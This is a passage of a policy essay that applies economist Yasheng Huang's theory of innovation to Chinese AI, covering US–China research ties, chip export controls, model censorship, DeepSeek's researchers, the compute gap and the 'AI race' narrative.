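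Publication records provide better evidence. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) used data from 2010 to 2021 to study investigations that the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, began in 2018. It found that the investigations reduced American scientists' productivity. Huang probably had this study in mind when he told the panel that life scientists had lost up to 11 percent of their output, although he attributed the loss to the China Initiative, a separate programme.

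Huang supports some limits on openness with China. At Hoover he said that nobody should be naive about Xi's China, which in 2017 set up a commission under Xi to combine civilian technology with military uses. He wants scientists and security experts to set the limits "field by field, product by product, and lab by lab". He argued that prosecutors lack the scientific knowledge to do this and so rely on race. He also objected to punishing people for collaborations that the US government had encouraged at the time.

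Glenn Tiffert, a Hoover historian on the same panel, pressed Huang on open research, saying that some of it is only a step or two from harmful applications and that foreign actors take what they want from it. Huang compared the problem to free speech, where the law protects almost everything but not shouting "fire" in a crowded theatre. The comparison is less helpful for AI, because a method for training a better model is useful to almost everyone, including an army, and nobody can tell from the method alone how it will be used.

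The two governments have since chosen the broader kind of limit. When they renewed their science agreement in December 2024, they left out AI, quantum computing and cybersecurity altogether, according to Poo (2025) in *US–China cooperation and competition in science and technology*. The agreement covers projects between government agencies, so universities can still work together on AI. But leaving these fields out goes against the approach of Huang (2024) in the *Nature* article *Why US-China relations are too important to be left to politicians*, which urged researchers to be realistic and find a safe path for collaboration.

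Huang's best point at Hoover may have been that cutting off Chinese collaborators would be acceptable if the United States paid for more science of its own, but that Congress was restricting collaboration and cutting funds at the same time. He cited an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, takes 17 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Wagner and Simon add that the United States is losing sight of Chinese work at the frontier. This matters more now than it did in 2018 because there is more of that work.

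### Decoupling and chips

Huang opposes decoupling, the deliberate cutting of economic and research ties. He said on Manifold that it would slow innovation in both countries and that a full break was impractical and possibly dangerous. He hoped the two governments would at least agree on a limit to how far relations could deteriorate, to avoid an accidental war. He blamed the loss of trust mostly on Xi, while his host, Steve Hsu, blamed American alarm at a stronger China.

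In these interviews and essays, Huang takes no clear position on chip export controls, the best-known part of decoupling. His general argument suggests that losing foreign components should make Chinese innovation more costly. But in 2018 he told Knight to expect progress in any field that needed a lot of capital and suited the government's aims, and he named "maybe even microchips".

The United States introduced its main chip export controls in October 2022. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes their aims as cutting China off from high-end AI chips and from the tools to make its own. China has still gained access to many restricted chips. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that smugglers brought in the equivalent of about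 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2025, roughly a third of China's AI computing power. Chinese companies also rent chips in foreign data centres. In December 2025, Trump allowed sales of the advanced H200 to approved Chinese buyers.

Even so, the shortage seems real. According to minutes of an investor meeting that the news service Yicai saw and DeepSeek has not confirmed, Liang said differences in computing power explained all of China's gap with the United States in talent, models and applications. He was raising money, which gave him a reason to say he lacked money and chips. He also said DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if it spent the whole funding round on computing. Some of the gap therefore comes from a shortage of capital, which would remain if Washington lifted the controls. In written testimony to a House committee in April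 2026, Kyle Chan likewise blamed US controls, weaker Chinese chips and scarcer capital.

Sun thinks the controls also strengthen the system they are meant to weaken. When foreign chips become scarce, companies turn to domestic computing, which local governments subsidise. In Beijing's Yizhuang development zone, a company with a computing bill of 10 million yuan gets 4 million back if it uses Chinese chips and 3 million if it uses foreign ones. Once its engineers have built everything around Chinese hardware, switching is expensive, and the company has more reason to do what officials want. Huang has not made this argument, but it should worry anyone who accepts his, because the controls would remove an outside source of variety and push private firms closer to the state.

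Sun admits that his loop works only while Chinese chips are good enough to train competitive models. The subsidies also continue a style of industrial policy China has used since the early 2000s, so American controls cannot fully explain them. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* similarly concludes that the controls limit China's access in the short term and spur its chip industry in the longer term. The minutes of DeepSeek's meeting name production capacity as the main constraint on Huawei's best AI systems, which suggests that the longer term has not yet arrived.

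Relaxing the controls may no longer reverse the process. The South China Morning Post reports that Beijing imposed a de facto ban on Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip, and continued to block the H200 after Washington permitted exports. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) estimates that American chipmakers would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year of a full decoupling. Mainland Chinese firms would gain only $9 billion of sales, less than their rivals in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan or Japan. These figures come from a model by a think tank that wants fewer controls, but they suggest that China would at first replace American suppliers mostly with other foreign ones.

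On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*. The commerce ministry says most AI technology will remain free to export. Because published work is exempt, the rules would most restrict companies that keep their technology private and want to take it abroad, roughly as Manus tried to do.

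## What the argument implies for Chinese AI

In December 2018 Huang told Knight that China was "surging ahead" in AI and big data. He said the government wanted these technologies for projects such as its social credit system, a group of schemes for rating how trustworthy people and companies are, and that developers faced few privacy complaints, safeguards or regulations. These are, if anything, advantages of a state that meets little opposition rather than of scope, so they do not fit easily with the theory he published five years later. But much of China's AI industry in 2018 worked on recognising faces and sorting data, often for the government.

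By August 2023 he was more doubtful about Chinese technology in general. He told The China Project that only government support remained of the sources of China's earlier success. On whether China could keep succeeding at the same rate, he said, "My conjecture is no." Kuo suggested that China had already built enough to "run on fumes" for a while. Huang replied that he didn't see how that could work for semiconductors, a highly collaborative industry. He had been more hopeful about microchips in 2018, but the American controls introduced since then gave him a good reason to change his mind.

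In the ChinaTalk interview published the following year, he called himself pessimistic about China "under the current policy model", which he thinks puts too much into high technology and too little into grassroots business. He still counted China's entrepreneurs and human capital as strengths. These later remarks are about Chinese technology and the economy as a whole, so they aren't a retraction of what he said about AI in 2018. He returned to AI in 2026 with *The China Shock in the AI Era*, which covers it alongside manufacturing.

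### When the state is the customer

"AI-tocracy" (2023), a study of facial recognition in China by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, provides good evidence for Huang's 2018 reasoning. They compared 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news reports, with almost 3 million government purchasing contracts. Local governments bought more facial recognition software and more cameras in the quarter after an episode of unrest.

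The purchases also seem to have reduced unrest. Some kinds of weather make protests more likely, and the economists found that such weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought a lot of the technology. In the two years after winning a contract, the companies that sold it produced about 49 percent more software products than before, including products for commercial customers, and became more likely to export.

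Beraja and his colleagues conclude that autocracy and AI innovation can reinforce each other, which challenges the view that repression must eventually stifle technology. But a count of software products doesn't measure how original they are. The deep learning methods behind modern facial recognition came largely from North American laboratories, and Chinese firms improved them, adapted them and sold them widely. Huang would call that scaling up, which he expects China to do well.

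### From Huang's theory to a forecast

A sceptic about Chinese AI can build an argument from Huang's work in four steps:

1. Invention at the frontier needs scope. Huang says this about technology in general, and his main evidence is from imperial China.
2. Chinese politics has reduced scope, especially since 2018. Huang says this directly.
3. The foreign sources that used to make up for the lack of scope are closing. Huang says this too, about Hong Kong, research and business.
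4. China will therefore not keep a lead in AI, or even parity. This is an inference. Huang's "conjecture" of 2023 comes close to it but was not about AI.

Even if the first three steps are right, the fourth holds only for invention. Huang told The China Project that China has a talent for scaling up fast, citing its 5G networks and the phone codes that controlled people's movements during the pandemic. Private companies supplied the technology in both cases.

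Huang summed up the difference as "Rebels create, conformists replicate." The idea came to him while he was reading a biography of Robert Oppenheimer. Many of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb were communists or sympathisers, which made them rebels in the United States. Huang guesses that the Soviet and Chinese scientists who built the bomb after them were also communists, but in their countries that made them conformists. He offered this only as an idea for his next book. But the Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit, so conformist countries sometimes achieve things before others do.

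In Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, the Chinese scholar Huang Ping takes a view similar to Yasheng Huang's but is more optimistic. Huang Ping thinks China takes technologies "from 1 to 10" rather than from 0 to 1, and he sees both strengths and weaknesses in a tradition that values application over breakthroughs.

In AI, however, it is often hard to tell replication from invention. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before answering. R1 looks like replication because OpenAI had shown a model of this kind four months earlier, but OpenAI had kept its method secret, so DeepSeek had to find one that worked, which it then published. DeepSeek had already invented a way to reduce the memory a model needs to handle long texts. In an interview with Liberation Daily, the neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo credited small teams that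 worked largely without supervision.

If Poo is right, DeepSeek had plenty of scope inside the company, even though China as a whole had less. This is compatible with Huang's argument, because he accepts that reform-era China combined economic competition with political uniformity. But the more variety a private laboratory can create for itself, the less useful Chinese politics is for predicting the future of Chinese AI.

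### Censorship as a test

Language models seem hard to censor, since they learn from enormous amounts of text and can produce almost any sentence. Stephen Roach, an economist at Yale, argued in 2023 that censorship would hold back China's models. This is Roach's argument, though Huang's theory might lead someone to expect the same.

Censorship could do this by limiting what a model learns or what it may say. On the first, Zheng Yongnian, a political scientist in Shenzhen, told The Korea Times (2025) that American companies had data from all over the world while China's was "isolated" because its internet was less open. This is a handicap in collecting Chinese-language text, but it matters less for a laboratory that can collect foreign web pages, scientific papers and computer code, most of which have nothing to do with Chinese politics.

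Companies must register a generative AI service with the authorities before offering it to the Chinese public. By the end of 2025, 748 services had registered, according to Lawfare. A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 says developers should test that their models refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a sample of acceptable ones. The second limit suggests that officials knew heavy-handed censorship would make the models useless and tried to limit it.

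Foreign users don't seem to mind the censorship much. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* reports that apps running on Chinese AI are among the most popular in the world. Many of the models are also open-weight, so anyone can download and alter their trained parameters. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided.

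The best open-weight models are Chinese, even though American and European developers also publish such models, without Chinese censorship. This is the best evidence that Roach overstated the harm censorship does to Chinese AI. The comparison is imperfect because the leading American companies keep their strongest models closed. Still, if censorship seriously damaged a model's general ability, Chinese developers should not be ahead in this group.

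None of this disproves Huang's theory, which is about variety among the people who have ideas. A government can allow engineers to argue freely about mathematics while forbidding everyone to discuss Tiananmen. Huang would worry that this arrangement does not last, or that it discourages people who question everything, but a test of this year's models would not show either effect.

### Who built DeepSeek

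The third step in the sceptic's argument, that China is losing its foreign sources of scope, matters only if Chinese laboratories still depend on them. Zegart and Johnston (2025) tested this dependence in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* by tracing the careers of the 223 researchers named on DeepSeek's first five major papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and only about a quarter had any ties to the United States.

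The Hoover Institution (2026) published Zegart and Johnston's update in June, after two more papers had raised the number of researchers to 356. They could establish affiliations for 271 of the researchers, and 53.5 percent of those (145) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, compared with 55.2 percent a year earlier. Among researchers who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China. Even among the 13 who had spent five or more years in America, most went back.

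These figures count against the view that Chinese AI depends on American training, but they are less damaging to Huang than the headline suggests. Of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, only ten (32 percent) belong to the wholly Chinese group, well below that group's share of the full pool. The rest either had experience abroad or had careers that Zegart and Johnston could not fully trace. The 80 researchers with an American affiliation were also the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each. This may be partly because older researchers have had more time to collect citations.

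DeepSeek is also only one company, and it is known for hiring young graduates of Chinese universities. And a career history can't show where someone's ideas came from. A researcher who has never left Hangzhou can read a Google paper the day it appears. Published research is a foreign source of scope that Beijing has little reason to cut off, since its own laboratories would suffer. American companies could cut it off by publishing less, and that may matter more to Chinese AI than student visas.

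### The gap and its causes

DeepSeek released V4, a major new model, on 24 April 2026 and said that it rivalled the leading closed American models on major benchmarks. Marina Zhang (2026) of the University of Technology Sydney sees V4 as part of Beijing's push for self-sufficiency in everything from models to chips. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, the White House science office has accused mainly Chinese groups of large-scale efforts to extract knowledge from American models. If these groups trained their own models on the American models' answers, that would be literal replication.

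In December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models are some months behind the best public models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so the real gap is wider. Huang's theory would predict a lag of a few months for a country that is better at scaling up than at inventing, but a shortage of chips would produce the same lag. American firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies around 10 percent, according to an estimate in Foreign Affairs.

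Comparing each side's results with its computing power is one way to separate the two explanations. If Chinese laboratories were short of ideas, they should do worse than their computing power would suggest. They seem to do better, staying within months of competitors whose industry has about seven times as much. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry adapting to its shortage of computing power through changes in hardware, open models and data. The comparison somewhat overstates China's performance, because following takes fewer resources than leading. Even so, a lack of ideas seems unlikely to be what holds these laboratories back.

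*How China achieved innovation without freedom* (Lind, 2025) offers a different theory of how an autocracy can innovate. Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, calls China's approach "smart authoritarianism". China's rulers keep political control but leave companies and scientists enough economic and intellectual freedom to be productive. Much of this is compatible with Huang's account of 1978 to 2018. Lind emphasises the regime's skill and Huang emphasises openness to the outside world, but the regime chose that openness.

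Lind and Huang differ over whether the arrangement can last. On Lind's account, Beijing can notice when control does too much harm and loosen it, and Xi's recent courtship of entrepreneurs looks like an attempt to do so. Huang thinks Xi has removed the political limits, such as the presidential term limit, that made the earlier balance possible, and that friendlier words to business will not restore it. R1 appeared seven years after Huang's end date for the reform era, which favours Lind so far, but its developers had studied and started their careers in the more open period. Lind herself says it "remains to be seen" whether Xi is right to boast that no force can stop China's scientific development.

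### Weak demand

Guo and Xu (2026) argue in *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution* that a "vicious cycle" of weak demand, overcapacity and deflation prevents China from leading, whatever its models can do. In such a cycle, factories make more than people can buy, so prices and profits fall. Companies then have less to spend on wages and new technology, and demand weakens again. This argument doesn't depend on scope, and optimists about China may find it harder to answer.

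Under this theory, unlike Huang's, China could invent a superb model and still gain little from it. Guo and Xu cite an International Monetary Fund forecast that AI could raise global output by 4 percent over a decade and American output by as much as 5.4 percent. Such gains come mostly from ordinary businesses using AI, and struggling businesses are slow to reorganise around a new tool.

Huang has a similar worry for a different reason. He told Mazzocco and Barocas that China's plans for science, semiconductors and other big projects need resources that will have to come from the private sector. If he is right, falling profits threaten the development of AI as well as its use.

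Angela Huyue Zhang argues that overcapacity helps Chinese AI because surplus production makes electric cars, drones and industrial robots very cheap, so they spread quickly (summarised in the Asia Global Institute's *Overcapacity is China’s biggest AI advantage*, 2026). Each machine then gathers data that companies can use to train AI for physical tasks. Yang and Zhang (2026) add that if the value of AI comes mainly from cheap and widespread use, the United States could build the best models and still lose the contest to shape the new industrial revolution.

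This argument is strong for robots but weaker for software, since a glut of drones doesn't help an accounting firm use a language model. It also requires manufacturers to survive on very low prices, which many already struggle to do. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how technologies spread, doubts that China is good at adoption. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he points to its limited use of earlier information technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skilled people. His doubts are awkward for both Huang and Zhang. Huang's theory allows China to excel at scaling up, but the state can't make a million small companies use a 5G network well, even if it can build masts everywhere.

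### The race narrative

In the race narrative, the United States and China are competing over AI and one of them will win. This view came close to being policy in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how tech leaders, investors and foundations appear to have persuaded the Biden administration that it had to stop China from being first to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Chips became the means of slowing China down. In another version of the narrative, China comes out ahead. The headline of TIME's *How China Caught Up on AI* adds that China "May Now Win the Future".

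Huang's argument gives reasons to distrust both versions. They treat the two countries as separate teams, although researchers move between them and a policy meant to slow the other country can also slow the one that adopts it. Race narratives also tend to credit the Chinese state with whatever Chinese companies achieve. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) rejects the race framework as an oversimplification but says that state planning drives Chinese AI innovation while private investment drives America's. Huang would object to the claim about China. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund, and a national AI fund invested only after the company was famous.

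Brookings also objects that the two countries have different goals. It finds the United States ahead in large models that act as software agents and China ahead in AI for machines. If so, each country could lead in what it cares about most, and asking who is winning would make little sense.

Huang's theory can also support a narrative about the AI race in which free countries are bound to win because autocracies can't invent. He doesn't say this, and he thinks too little scale has kept the United States from agreeing on climate change and gun control. The reception of his 2003 article on India and China is another reason not to use his views about institutions to predict a winner. *China's Innovative Capacity Is Underestimated*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports a conference at which scholars argued that the usual frameworks make China look less innovative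 than it is. A sceptic who relies on Huang alone could easily underestimate China in the same way.

Huang's theory largely leaves out computing power, which both governments now treat as decisive. It also assumes that people do the inventing, but AI systems now write most of the code at the leading American laboratories and do a growing share of the research. As that share rises, a country's supply of new ideas will depend less on what its citizens are free to think and more on how many chips it can run. This favours the United States for a reason unrelated to its politics. However, a thousand copies of one model working on the same problem are a good example of what Huang calls scale. If the copies tend to try the same things, laboratories will still need people who disagree with one another, and Huang's question about where such people can flourish will still matter.
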